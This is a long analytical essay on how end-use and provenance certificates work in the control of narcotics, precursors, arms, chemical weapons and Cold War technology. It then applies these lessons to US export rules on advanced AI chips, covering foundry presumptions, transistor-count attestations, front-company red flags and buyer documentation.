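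Officials were already worried about forged import certificates in the 1930s. The League's committee recommended that the importing government send a duplicate of each certificate directly to the exporting government, so that officials could spot a forged certificate when no duplicate arrived. It also noted that in some countries merchants filled in the official forms and officials only checked them. Some members thought it would be safer for officials to fill them in. The INCB now runs an electronic system that lets governments exchange authorisations without traders handling any paper.

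On the League's model form, the importing ministry declares itself satisfied that the consignment is needed solely for medical or scientific purposes. Like any end-use statement, this concerns something the signer cannot yet observe, but the Zambian government has much more control over the outcome than a foreign exporter would. The 1961 treaty obliges it to license everyone who trades in the drugs and to make manufacturers, traders and hospitals record every quantity they acquire or dispose of and keep the records for at least two years. An inspector can therefore trace the twenty kilograms on the certificate through the wholesaler's books to the hospitals.

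### How much leaks out of the legal trade

The INCB wrote in its annual report for 2024 that it had identified only one case in recent years in which traffickers diverted psychotropic substances, such as sedatives and stimulants, from international trade. *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (UN Information Service, 2026), a press release, describes the diversion of legally made drugs in general as "very low". These claims come from the body that runs the system, and they cover only detected cases. Traffickers can also get heroin and fentanyl from illegal producers, so they have less need to divert drugs from the legal trade than they once did.

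Still, the history of the less tightly controlled sedatives suggests that the paperwork matters. A 1971 treaty required import and export authorisations only for the more dangerous psychotropic substances. During the 1970s and 1980s, traffickers diverted the others from legal trade on a large scale. In 1985, 1987 and 1993, the UN's Economic and Social Council asked governments to require authorisations for these as well. All the major trading countries now do, and the diversion has almost stopped. Most of these governments presumably already opposed drug trafficking in 1975, so their opposition was evidently not enough without a document for each shipment.

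The UN Information Service gives the credit to the estimates. The permits may deserve more of it, at least for psychotropic substances. Governments file similar forecasts for these substances, called assessments, but the limits are loose in practice. In 2023 the INCB counted 310 cases, across 101 countries and territories, in which imports of a substance exceeded the assessment, and 64 governments had not fully revised their figures for at least three years. If the assessments were the main thing preventing diversion, so many breaches should have led to more than one known diversion. However, governments began filing assessments for these drugs around the same time as they extended the permits, so nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

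The Board also matches records, as the Kimberley Process does for diamonds, but follows up mismatches more persistently. For 2022 it raised 745 significant discrepancies in the psychotropic trade with 114 governments, of which 65 replied. It also asked 32 countries about mismatches in their narcotics figures for 2023, and 21 had answered by November 2024. Most of the answers attributed the mismatches to clerical mistakes, a failure to mark certain lightly controlled preparations as such, or transit countries listed as trading partners. In some cases a country stood by its figure and the Board went back to the trading partner. Hundreds of innocent mismatches a year make a real theft much harder to spot, particularly in a country that doesn't reply to the Board.

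Estimates that are too low can also do harm. INCB (2026) reports that people in developing countries get far less morphine than they need although the world has enough raw material, and suggests that some governments' estimates may not reflect their patients' needs. The Board considers national consumption of opioid painkillers "very inadequate" below 100 standard daily doses per million people per day, and Africa averaged 42 in 2023. A regulator that has poor hospital data and fears diversion can file a low estimate, which other governments must then respect.

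### Precursors and the power to object

Precursors are chemicals that can be used to make drugs, though most also have ordinary industrial uses. In 2024 governments notified one another of nearly 28,000 shipments, totalling 32,000 tons and 5 billion litres, according to the INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025). A 1988 UN convention lets an importing government demand advance notice of shipments, rather than requiring two permits for each one. By November 2024, 121 governments had done so.

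Officials in the exporting country enter the planned shipment in PEN Online, a secure website the Board launched in 2006. Their counterparts in the importing country can then look up the buyer, ask whether it really uses the chemical, and object before the shipment leaves. If they do nothing, the exporting country will often let the shipment go ahead. The importing government therefore promises nothing under this system, and its silence may mean either that it checked the buyer and had no concerns or that nobody looked at the notice. Officials have viewed 85 percent of the roughly 500,000 notices sent since 2006, leaving about 75,000 unopened.

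In March 2025 a notice led authorities to stop three tons of 1-boc-4-piperidone, from which traffickers could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tons of fentanyl. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, puts this at up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses, which is the upper estimate divided into two-milligram doses. The chemical had come under international control only in December 2024. If the order had gone through four months earlier, the exporting country would have had no treaty duty to notify anyone.

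Notice does not always prevent diversion. In its report on precursors for 2024, the INCB described the suspected diversion of half a ton each of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, both raw materials for methamphetamine, on the way from Europe to Africa, even though the exporting side had properly given notice of the shipment. Governments also file estimates of how much of certain precursors they legitimately need, but some of these are more than ten years old, and several countries claimed to need far more than they imported. An exporting official who checks an order against an inflated estimate will see nothing wrong.

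Traffickers have also moved to chemicals outside the lists. Over the year to November 2024, police and customs reported more than 500 incidents through the Board's information exchange, involving 147 substances, of which only 18 were under international control. The Board has set up a voluntary version of PEN Online for unlisted chemicals, and China requires exporters of certain chemicals to obtain a letter of non-objection before shipping to particular countries. Under the Chinese rule, a sale cannot go ahead if an enquiry goes unanswered, so traders rather than the public bear the consequences of an official's inattention.

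### The Cold War import certificate

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on military technology for the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris called COCOM. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described it as an informal organisation without a treaty, whose members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. Members agreed on lists of goods, and each enforced them under its own law. An American company could therefore legally export a computer to Munich, and the United States needed some assurance that the computer would not be sent on to Moscow.

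The members addressed this with two documents. The Munich buyer applied to the West German government for an import certificate, promising to bring the computer into West Germany and not to send it elsewhere without permission. The government certified that the buyer had made this promise. The buyer sent the certificate to the American seller, who used it to support an application for an export licence. After delivery, the US authorities could ask for a delivery verification, in which West German officials confirmed that the computer had arrived and had come under their country's export controls.

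This was a more modest promise than the drug certificate. Officials in Bonn promised only that West German law would apply if the Munich firm tried to sell the computer abroad, and did not vouch for what the firm would do with it. The narrower promise was easier to keep, because customs officers can police a border more easily than what happens inside a factory.

The arrangement depended on each member enforcing its own controls, and some were more willing to do so than others. According to a paper in the Reagan Library, one of the US government's negotiating aims was to coordinate import certificates and delivery verifications better. Some countries outside COCOM also cooperated. Switzerland, which was neutral, issued import certificates from the early 1950s, largely because Swiss industry needed American goods and Washington might otherwise have withheld them.

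Smugglers had an easier time in countries whose governments had neither the alliance's motive nor Switzerland's. Washington licensed a large VAX computer system, made by the American firm Digital Equipment, for a company in South Africa. The company was a front for Richard Müller, a West German dealer, who was shipping the system on to the Soviet Union. In 1983 customs officers in Hamburg and Sweden seized parts of it as it passed through their countries.

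During a debate over whether to treat some Soviet allies more leniently than the Soviet Union, British officials told the National Academies that East European guarantees against diversion were suspect at best and more likely worthless, so schemes to verify them would be of little use. This reasoning is slightly odd, because verification matters most when a guarantee can't be trusted, but they presumably meant that a government that wanted the technology to reach Moscow would also control what inspectors saw.

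### Propeller mills for Leningrad

The most damaging paperwork fraud of the COCOM years concerned milling machines for cutting ship propellers, and it involved no import certificate. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker about half owned by Toshiba, agreed to sell four of the machines to the Soviet Union. Each could move its cutting heads along nine axes at once, which lets a shipyard shape a large, curved blade very smoothly. Smoother, better-shaped propellers make less noise under water, and navies track submarines by their noise.

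COCOM rules barred the sale, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler two-axis machine, and the ministry allowed the export. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that steered the machines and also described them in its papers as equipment for a simpler tool. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983.

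In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the sale, wrote to COCOM in Paris with the details. Neither government had discovered the sale through its own checks. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial and dropped the matter. They changed their minds in 1987, after the United States pressed them with further evidence and Norway opened its own investigation. Norwegian police later reported that firms elsewhere in western Europe had made similar sales.

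In 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, about $16,000, over a sale worth roughly $17 million, and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The consequences outside the Japanese courts were more severe. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years. How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is still disputed, because its submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

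A promise from the buyer would not have helped, because the buyer was the Soviet state and wanted the machines for the purpose COCOM feared. The lie was about the number of axes on a machine in a Japanese factory, which a ministry engineer could have checked in an afternoon. The case therefore supports inspecting goods before export more than it supports doubting end-use statements. The exporting government also deserves some attention, because Japan's ministry existed largely to help Japanese firms sell abroad, and when someone accused one of them it was rather quick to believe the firm.

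### Arms and the promise not to re-export

In the arms trade, the usual document is an end-user certificate, signed by the government or armed force that will receive the weapons. There is no single worldwide form. A list of standard elements for small arms, which the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed in 2004, covers most of what a careful exporting state now wants to see:

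- the type and quantity of the weapons, or the number of the contract
- the exporter, the end user and the country of final destination
- an assurance that only the stated end user will use them, for the stated purpose
- a promise not to re-export them without the exporting state's written consent
- the name, position and original signature of the official who signs, with a date and a register number

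The promise about re-export matters most, because small arms last for decades and armies regularly dispose of old stock. It lets the exporting state veto a resale, but only if the owner asks permission or somebody notices the sale.

The simplest fraud is a forged signature. In 2002 UN investigators reported that a dealer in Belgrade had sent some 200 tonnes of old Yugoslav weapons to Liberia, then under a UN arms embargo, in a series of flights between June and August. The licence application rested on a Nigerian end-user certificate, which the Nigerian government said was false. Yugoslav officials could probably have exposed it by calling the defence ministry in Abuja, if they got the number from their own embassy and not from the letterhead. The drug scheme avoids this problem by having one government write directly to the other, but most arms-exporting countries still receive the certificate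 from the seller, who got it from the broker.

A false certificate with a genuine signature can be worse than a forged one, because checking the signature makes the certificate seem reliable. In March 1999 Ukraine sent 68 tonnes of weapons to Burkina Faso after the commander of that country's presidential guard signed a certificate naming it as the final destination. UN investigators found that aircraft had carried the weapons on to Liberia within weeks, and that Liberia's president was supplying the rebels in Sierra Leone. If a Ukrainian official had called Ouagadougou to check the certificate, they would have been told, correctly, that it was genuine.

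Governments that have no rebels to supply also break the promise. In 2003 and 2004 Switzerland sold more than 200,000 hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates, which promised not to pass them on. After a photograph of a Swiss grenade in Syria appeared in 2012, the two countries investigated and concluded that the Emirates had given some of the grenades to Jordan in 2004, and that these had apparently gone from there to Syria. Switzerland suspended arms licences for the Emirates for a few weeks. It also began to insist on the right to inspect weapons after delivery, as some other exporters do.

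Germany, by contrast, kept its promise to Switzerland in 2022. It wanted to give Ukraine about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft guns, but had promised years earlier not to pass the ammunition on without Swiss consent. Switzerland refused two requests because Swiss law forbids arms exports to a country at war, and Germany ordered new ammunition from a German manufacturer. The German government disagreed with the restriction and thought Ukrainian cities were suffering because of it. It presumably complied because it expects other countries to honour German certificates and because press coverage would have made a breach impossible to hide.

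### Chemicals for states outside the treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Members may not sell non-members any chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2, the treaty's two more dangerous categories. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. A member may sell these to a non-member if the non-member's government first supplies an end-use certificate.

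The importing country's government has to state the types and quantities of the chemicals, what they are for, and the names and addresses of the end users. It also has to promise that the users will employ them only for purposes the treaty allows and will not transfer them again. The certificate thus commits a government that has not joined the treaty, in writing, to part of it for these particular goods. It also requires the importer to identify itself to its own officials. Both are useful against a private firm or an armed group that tries to buy precursors without the government's knowledge.

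The certificate offers almost no protection when the importing government itself wants the weapons. Syria stayed outside the convention until 2013 while it built up a stock of sarin and other agents. That year Germany disclosed that it had licensed the export to Syria, between 2002 and 2006, of more than 100 tonnes of chemicals with both civilian and military uses. They included hydrogen fluoride, which can be used to refine aluminium or to make sarin. The treaty's certificate did not apply because these were not Schedule 3 chemicals, but German officials faced the same kind of question and had judged the stated civilian uses plausible. In 2013 they said they had no evidence of misuse, but they had no good way to look for it, because only the Syrian government could inspect Syrian factories.

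The treaty's drafters saw that the certificate might not be enough, and told members to consider within five years whether sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members needed further measures, but members have never agreed on any. The problem has shrunk mainly because most of the countries concerned have joined the treaty and so accept international inspection of their declared chemical plants. A non-member's certificate does not provide for such inspection.

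### Does the importing government have to care?

People who work on export controls often say that end-use documents prevent diversion only where the importing government wants to prevent it. The schemes for drugs, weapons and Cold War technology differ enough to test this claim.

| Scheme | Who makes the promise | Who checks it, and when | Does the importing government want to prevent diversion? |
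|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotic drugs | The importing government | Both governments, before shipment and on arrival; local inspectors afterwards | Usually, since its own people would suffer |
| Precursor notices | Nobody; the importing government may object | The importing government, before shipment | Usually, but it may lack staff |
| COCOM import certificate | The buyer, with its government's certification | The exporting state before licensing; the importing state on arrival, if asked, and at its border | Mostly, from alliance or for access to US goods |
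| Arms end-user certificate | The receiving government or force | The exporting state before licensing, and occasionally afterwards | Varies; sometimes it is the diverter |
| Schedule 3 chemicals | The non-member's government | The exporting state, before shipment | Varies; it may want the weapons itself |

The table supports the claim fairly well. The drug scheme works best, and it is the one where the importing government has the clearest reason of its own to prevent diversion. In Burkina Faso, the government's own officer signed the false certificate, so checking it could not have helped. But a comparison of only five schemes can't prove much. The drug scheme also has better record-keeping than the others, although governments may have built those better records because they cared more about preventing diversion.

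The diversion of sedatives in the 1970s suggests that a government's willingness to stop diversion is not enough. Most governments disapproved of it, but it continued until they required a permit for each shipment. The suspected diversion of ephedrine bound from Europe to Africa, despite a properly sent notice, is similar evidence for drug precursors. A sincere government may have only three officials to read several hundred notices. The forged Nigerian certificate deceived the Yugoslav authorities although Nigeria had no part in the fraud and said so as soon as investigators asked.

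Germany's ammunition is the better test of whether willingness is necessary, and in that case "only" looks too strong. The German government wanted to do what the certificate forbade. Switzerland issued its Cold War import certificates to secure its own supplies, without having joined the embargo. Both kept their promises because their standing as customers mattered more to them than the goods. The Emirates lost a few weeks of Swiss licences, which they evidently found tolerable.

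A certificate can therefore work even if the importing government does not share the exporter's purpose, but that government needs a reason to keep its promise, and the exporter needs to find out fairly soon if it does not. When the importer's own interest does not provide that reason, the exporter's leverage can, though leverage tends to weaken when there are other sellers or the exporter does not want to lose the customer. If the importing government actively wants the forbidden use, as Syria did, leverage must also overcome that desire, and an exporter would be unwise to treat the certificate as more than a record of who made a false promise.

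A government may also want to prevent one kind of diversion but not care about another. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for anyone who exports or trans-ships high-performance AI chips of US origin, which gives it roughly the legal power over the servers in Johor that West Germany had over the computer in Munich. It has good reason to use that power, because it could lose access to American chips if it gained a reputation for smuggling. It has much less reason to care which foreign companies rent the servers, since those tenants help to pay for the data centres. A signed promise from the Malaysian government that the servers will stay in Johor would therefore deserve much more trust than one about who will use them. China's government signs end-user statements for some American goods, but there the United States is asking for help with a restriction that China openly opposes.

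## Certifying who designed and made a chip

A statement about who designed and made a chip concerns past events, unlike a promise about the future of the servers in Johor. It is therefore the closest thing in these controls to a provenance certificate, and it should be easier to get right than the origin of a diamond. In 2024, however, TSMC, the world's largest foundry, seems to have been wrong about who its own customer was.

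### A TSMC die in a Huawei processor

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. (A die is the bare piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits.) US export controls should have prevented Huawei from ordering one. In 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei using American technology. The restriction applies to TSMC in Taiwan because all advanced foundries depend on American machines or software. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

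TSMC alerted the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm with ties to the bitcoin-machine maker Bitmain, and that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In January 2025, BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List too. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million dies matching the design.

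If these reports are right, nobody needed to forge anything. TSMC could truthfully have certified that it made the die in Taiwan, on its 7-nanometre process, to fill an order from Sophgo. It was wrong about who wanted the die and, presumably, about what the finished chip could do, since Sophgo, as a Chinese firm, could not lawfully have bought a chip above the BIS performance limits for itself either. TSMC relied heavily on Sophgo's word for both.

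The Huawei case is more encouraging about verifying who manufactured a chip. Each foundry's transistors and wiring have characteristic shapes and dimensions, so a laboratory can identify the manufacturer from the silicon years later, even if the paperwork is false. Diamond valuers have no comparable method. But the laboratory needs a specimen, and Huawei was already selling the processors by the time TechInsights had one.

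### What a foundry must now presume

BIS had already required foundries, from 2023, to be suspicious of any chip that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is stacked in layers beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. For scale, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Apple's A17 Pro, a phone chip from 2023, has 19 billion.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced this approach, it described several faults in the warning sign. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the bureau's performance limits. A customer could order a die just under that count and hire a packager to build it into something larger. The foundry could not easily work out the performance, because its contract might forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file does not reliably show how the finished chip will perform.

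The rule of 16 January 2025 therefore reversed the default. A foundry or packager must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, and get a licence wherever such a chip would need one, unless somebody BIS trusts vouches for it. In the rule's introduction, BIS writes that the risk of a designer misrepresenting its chips "is not hypothetical", though it does not name Huawei.

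Logic chips calculate rather than store data. "Advanced" here means that the foundry used a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one, or built non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. The foundry runs the process, so a customer can't mislead it about either fact. The presumption covers many harmless chips, since the 16/14-nanometre generation is about ten years old and phones, televisions and cars use it.

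An approved designer can remove the presumption by stating its chip's TPP and performance density (TPP divided by die area). The foundry may rely on that statement, but a chip whose figures exceed the limits is still controlled. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the payments company Block, which designs bitcoin-mining chips.

A designer that is not on the list can count as "authorised" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, A:1 and A:5, that mostly belong to the international export-control arrangements. It must not be a restricted-country company or be located in a restricted country, and it must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. This status was meant to cover designers until they were approved. After a cut-off date, only designers that have applied for approval have the status, and only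 for 180 days. The date was originally 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December, partly to give the agency more time to process applications.

The foundry can also remove the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, if it packages the die itself outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Any of 24 approved packagers can give the same attestation, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel as well as independent packagers such as ASE and Amkor.

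Nobody counts individual transistors. The foundry takes the number that its process *can* fit into a square millimetre and multiplies it by the area of the die:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

Suppose a process can fit 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. A die of 300 square millimetres then counts as 27 billion transistors, just under the limit, and a package with two such dies counts as 54 billion, well over it. Huawei's later Ascend 910C reportedly pairs two dies, so the count has to cover the whole package, and the packager's statement matters. Real designs seldom fill the silicon as densely as the process allows, so the method usually overstates the true number. It also prevents a customer from lowering the count by claiming to have left half the die empty.

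BIS also had to decide which companies had strong enough reasons to tell the truth. A packager that attested a false count could lose its place on the list and, with it, much of its advanced business. BIS reasoned that designers in Taiwan and the listed countries are less likely to misstate what their chips can do, because their governments share the American interest in preventing diversion or have other reasons to see that companies comply. It excluded restricted-country companies because they might face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information". This extends the argument about importing governments to the country where a design firm has its head office. Head office location is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a front company can choose where to register.

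The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on authorised designers. The report gives the designer's name, address and contact, and the product names, model numbers (if known) and quantities of controlled or presumed-controlled chips sold. It also includes a vetting form with questions about whether the firm is genuine, whether it or any other party to the deal appears on a US screening list, whether a freight forwarder is named as the final destination and whether anyone is paying too much. The foundry must resolve any problem the answers reveal before going ahead. The first reports were due on 31 May 2025.

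### The tightening of November 2026

The attestation of transistor counts could be true and still let the wrong customer through. 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes the scheme that BIS wanted to stop, in which Chinese investors set up a disguised design firm in Southeast Asia that keeps its transistor counts below the limit and has a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make its AI chips. Presumably the buyer would then connect many small chips to do the work of a few large ones, with some loss of speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists making Chinese-designed chips at foreign foundries, along with renting and smuggling, as the three routes to computing power that the November rule was written to close.

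Since 19 November, attestations of the transistor count no longer help a designer if it or its ultimate parent is in certain countries. The countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil, and those that BIS lists for concerns about national security (group D:1, which includes Russia and Vietnam), missiles (D:4, which covers much of the Middle East) or arms embargoes (D:5). Such a designer generally needs to be approved or authorised. The National Law Review advises foundries to screen their customers again for both their own location and that of their ultimate parent, because a firm in Taiwan with a parent in Singapore is also affected.

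BIS also added a licence requirement for exports to any destination of controlled or presumed-controlled chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. This closed a gap in the 2025 rule, which had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. After BIS stopped enforcing that requirement in May 2025, it seems that foundries could send presumed-controlled chips to many countries without a licence.

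The position for different designers is now roughly this:

| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list | Designer's own statement is enough | No change |
| Authorised, for example a start-up in Germany | Foundry reports to BIS | No change, though the status is temporary |
| In Singapore, or with a parent there | Foundry or approved packager could attest a low count | Needs approval, otherwise the chip needs a licence |
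| In Chile, with no parent elsewhere | Foundry or approved packager could attest a low count | Still can, but a chip over the limit needs a licence |

This shuts out some designers that have nothing to do with China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers of advanced chips in Israel cannot be authorised because Israel is outside the eligible groups, so any that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption. 이형두 notes that the users of the counting routes were mainly small design firms without approved status, and that six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, so some of the burden falls on Korean companies that broke no rule.

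TSMC reacted within days. It is halting some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It is also checking customers' owners, overseas subsidiaries, packagers and shipping routes. Most Chinese designers will be limited to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

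Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a report by Nikkei Asia that designers outside China are waiting too, including makers of phone and car chips. The presumption had applied to chips at 16 nanometres or finer since January 2025, so the article overstates the change when it says that earlier controls covered only high-performance AI chips and that the new rule extends them to everything at 16 nanometres or finer. In November, BIS removed an easy way for some designers to escape the presumption. TSMC has not confirmed the wider pause, as The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes, and nobody has published how many shipments it affects.

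In 2025 BIS preferred the manufacturing process and the transistor count because a foundry and a packager could verify them. By late 2026 it had decided that, for designers in some countries, verified facts about the chip were not enough and the company had to be assessed too. This probably makes the control stronger, but it also shifts the burden of proof from measurement, which foundries do very well, to background checks, in which they have no special expertise.

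### A first order from an unknown firm

Suppose a three-year-old design firm in Dublin asks a Taiwanese foundry for 400,000 dies of 300 square millimetres each, on a 7-nanometre process. It says they will go into traffic cameras, and it wants the foundry to send the finished wafers to a packager that the firm has chosen. Ireland is one of the eligible countries, so the firm can be authorised if it supplies the information. This is what the foundry would know:

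| Question | What the foundry has to go on | Verified or trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Which process, and how many dies? | Its own production records | Verified |
| How many transistors in each die? | Density × area | Verified, as an upper estimate |
| How many dies in each package, and is there HBM? | The packager's statement, unless the foundry does the packaging | Trusted, with good reason if the packager is approved |
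| What is the TPP? | The customer's data sheet | Trusted until somebody tests a finished chip |
| Who owns the firm? | Company registers and the firm's own declaration | Partly verified; nominee shareholders can hide an owner |
| Who drew the circuit? | Meetings with engineers, their work histories, earlier products | Mostly trusted |
| Who will get the finished chips? | The customer's sales plan | Trusted |

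The foundry knows less about the people involved than about the chip. BIS (2026) requires an independent laboratory in the United States to verify the performance of H200-class chips going to China, but nobody has to verify the performance of the Dublin firm's camera chip.

A front company is a firm that places the order on behalf of somebody who could not lawfully place it. Several things might give it away:

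- The firm has twelve employees and no earlier product, although a design at 7 nanometres usually costs many millions of dollars and takes a large team.
- The engineers who answer the foundry's technical questions work for another company.
- Money arrives from a third party, or the firm accepts a high price without haggling.
- The order is too large for the stated product. 400,000 chips would be a lot of traffic cameras for a new supplier.
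- The die has connections for HBM, which a traffic camera doesn't need, or a wide connection along one edge that makes sense only if a second die will sit beside it.
- After the foundry has finished its checks, the firm changes the packager or the delivery address.

Clues in the chip's design are probably the most useful, because a front company can hire a convincing chief executive much more easily than it can disguise what its circuit is for. They may also be the hardest to use if the contract stops the foundry from studying the design. Regulators could fix this at fairly low cost by requiring such contracts to permit a check for HBM and die-to-die connections. TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before 2020, so it could also have compared new orders with that older design if its contracts had allowed it.

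Checking for signs of an empty shell would not have caught Sophgo, which was a real company with its own engineers and products. A real firm that lends its name to someone else's order passes almost every check on whether it exists. To catch it, the foundry would have to ask whether the design fits the firm's business, and then ask to see the products that contain the chips. The quarterly reports help a little. If the Dublin firm reports 400,000 chips and nobody can find its cameras on sale, a BIS analyst has a lead, although by then the chips have gone.

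A dishonest investor could also use the country lists to choose where to register a firm, such as Dublin instead of Singapore. This would take some months and lawyers' fees. An established record is much harder to fake. When BIS and other agencies consider a designer for the approved list, they review its history of buying advanced chips, its compliance record and its ownership. Approved firms must also report material changes promptly. This matters because a firm that had an honest owner when it was approved could have a different one a year later.

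### Three meanings of "origin"

Certifying where a chip came from can mean any of three things, and these differ widely for Huawei's processor.

Customs officers use the country of manufacture to assess tariffs, but it can be hard to determine because a foundry may make a die in Taiwan and a packager may finish the chip in Malaysia. US customs officials have often treated the place of packaging as the origin. In April 2025, China's semiconductor industry association told importers to declare the place where the foundry made the wafer. The same chip can therefore be correctly declared as Malaysian in Los Angeles and Taiwanese in Shanghai. The country of manufacture matters little for export controls, since BIS claims authority over a Taiwanese chip because of the American technology used to make it. A certificate could have correctly listed Taiwan as the origin of the die in the Ascend 910B.

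The 2025 rule is mainly about the identity of the designer, which shows whose product the chip is and therefore whose statement about its performance to believe. A certificate naming Sophgo would have correctly identified who placed the order, but apparently not who was behind it. The designer can also be hard to define, because firms buy ready-made circuit blocks from one another and hire outside engineers to lay them out. A certifier has to decide whether the designer is the company that owns the plans, the one that drew them or the one that pays for the wafers. In an ordinary order, one company often fills all three roles, but a front company works by separating them.

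Certifying the identity of an individual chip is a separate task, because the certificate has to establish that this chip, and not another of the same model, left the factory on a particular day. A foundry and packager can trace a die to its position on a particular wafer, and the packager can mark a number on the case. Some chips hold a secret key with which they can prove their identity. The quarterly reports to BIS give models and quantities but no individual numbers, so an inspector who found one of the Dublin firm's chips in Shenzhen could not tell from the report alone which shipment it came from.

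An exporter could establish that Nvidia designed the dies in a server in Johor, that TSMC made them in Taiwan, and that each processor has its own number. If somebody then shipped the server to Shenzhen, all three statements would still be true, but none would show who was using it.

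## Documents the seller must file about a chip buyer

A chip company can prove who designed and made a chip without its customer's help. To get an export licence, the seller must also tell BIS who will receive the chip and what they will do with it, and it relies heavily on the customer for that information. The hundred servers in the hypothetical Johor sale have needed a licence since 19 November 2026, so the Californian server maker would now have to collect documents about the recipient and intended use.

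### From the buyer's signature to the loading dock

The Singapore company and the data centre in Johor both sign a Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser, usually on BIS's Form 711. The data centre describes its business and ticks a box for whether it will use the goods itself, build them into a product, resell them or re-export them. Both signers promise to report any change in the facts or their intentions, and not to resell or re-export the goods where US rules forbid it. They must also name any outsider who helped fill in the form. Like the BIS definition of an end user, the boxes suit a data centre poorly, because the operator can truthfully tick the one for its own use even if it will rent every chip to outside customers.

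For most licensed sales to mainland China worth more than $50,000, the buyer obtains an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, which covers the importer, the end user, the goods and their intended use. The ministry can find out whether a Chinese firm exists and does the kind of business it claims, which a seller in California can't easily do. It is a much less reliable source on whether the Chinese army will use the chips, because Beijing opposes the controls. The ministry can also block a purchase by withholding its signature, so American permission may not be enough for sales of Nvidia's H200. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* treats it as an open question whether Beijing will let its companies buy the chip.

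The exporter then applies through SNAP-R, the online filing system of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), giving the parties, quantity, value and intended use. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments can also review the application. BIS estimates that its general application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete, though an exporter gathering evidence for an H200 licence surely needs far longer.

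If BIS approves an application, it can cut the quantity, restrict the use or require reports. The exporter must send these conditions in writing to the companies they bind. A condition puts the data centre under a duty in US law, where previously it had only made a promise to its supplier, but it doesn't make a breach easier for the exporter to notice.

Just before the servers leave, the exporter or its freight agent files an electronic record with the US government listing the licence number, consignee, destination, quantity and value. Customs officers can compare this record with the crates and the licence. It is the best-checked document of the set because the goods and the officers are both still in the United States, but it covers only the departure.

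### When a seller counts as knowing

Many US controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use. The law also forbids a sale if the seller knows that a violation is about to happen. Legally, knowledge covers future events as well as present facts.

If the Singapore buyer emails the server maker's sales team that the machines will go on to Shenzhen, the company has actual knowledge. If the buyer instead asks for Chinese-language manuals, refuses installation in Johor and wants the crates left unopened at a warehouse, the high probability of diversion could be enough to count as knowledge. A manager can't protect the company by telling the sales team not to ask who owns the buyer, because that is wilful avoidance.

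BIS's general guidance is fairly kind to sellers who have seen nothing odd. Without a warning sign, or a rule that expressly requires more, an exporter may accept what a customer tells it and repeat it in its own filings. Once a warning sign appears, the exporter has to look into it, and if it can't find an innocent explanation it should stop or take the matter to BIS. BIS publishes a list of these "red flags", which include:

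- The customer is reluctant to explain what the product is for, or is vague about whether it will stay in the country.
- The product doesn't fit the customer's business, or the customer has little business history.
- The customer offers cash for something that buyers normally finance.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The customer knows little about the product's performance but wants it anyway.
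- A freight firm appears as the final destination, or the route makes no sense.

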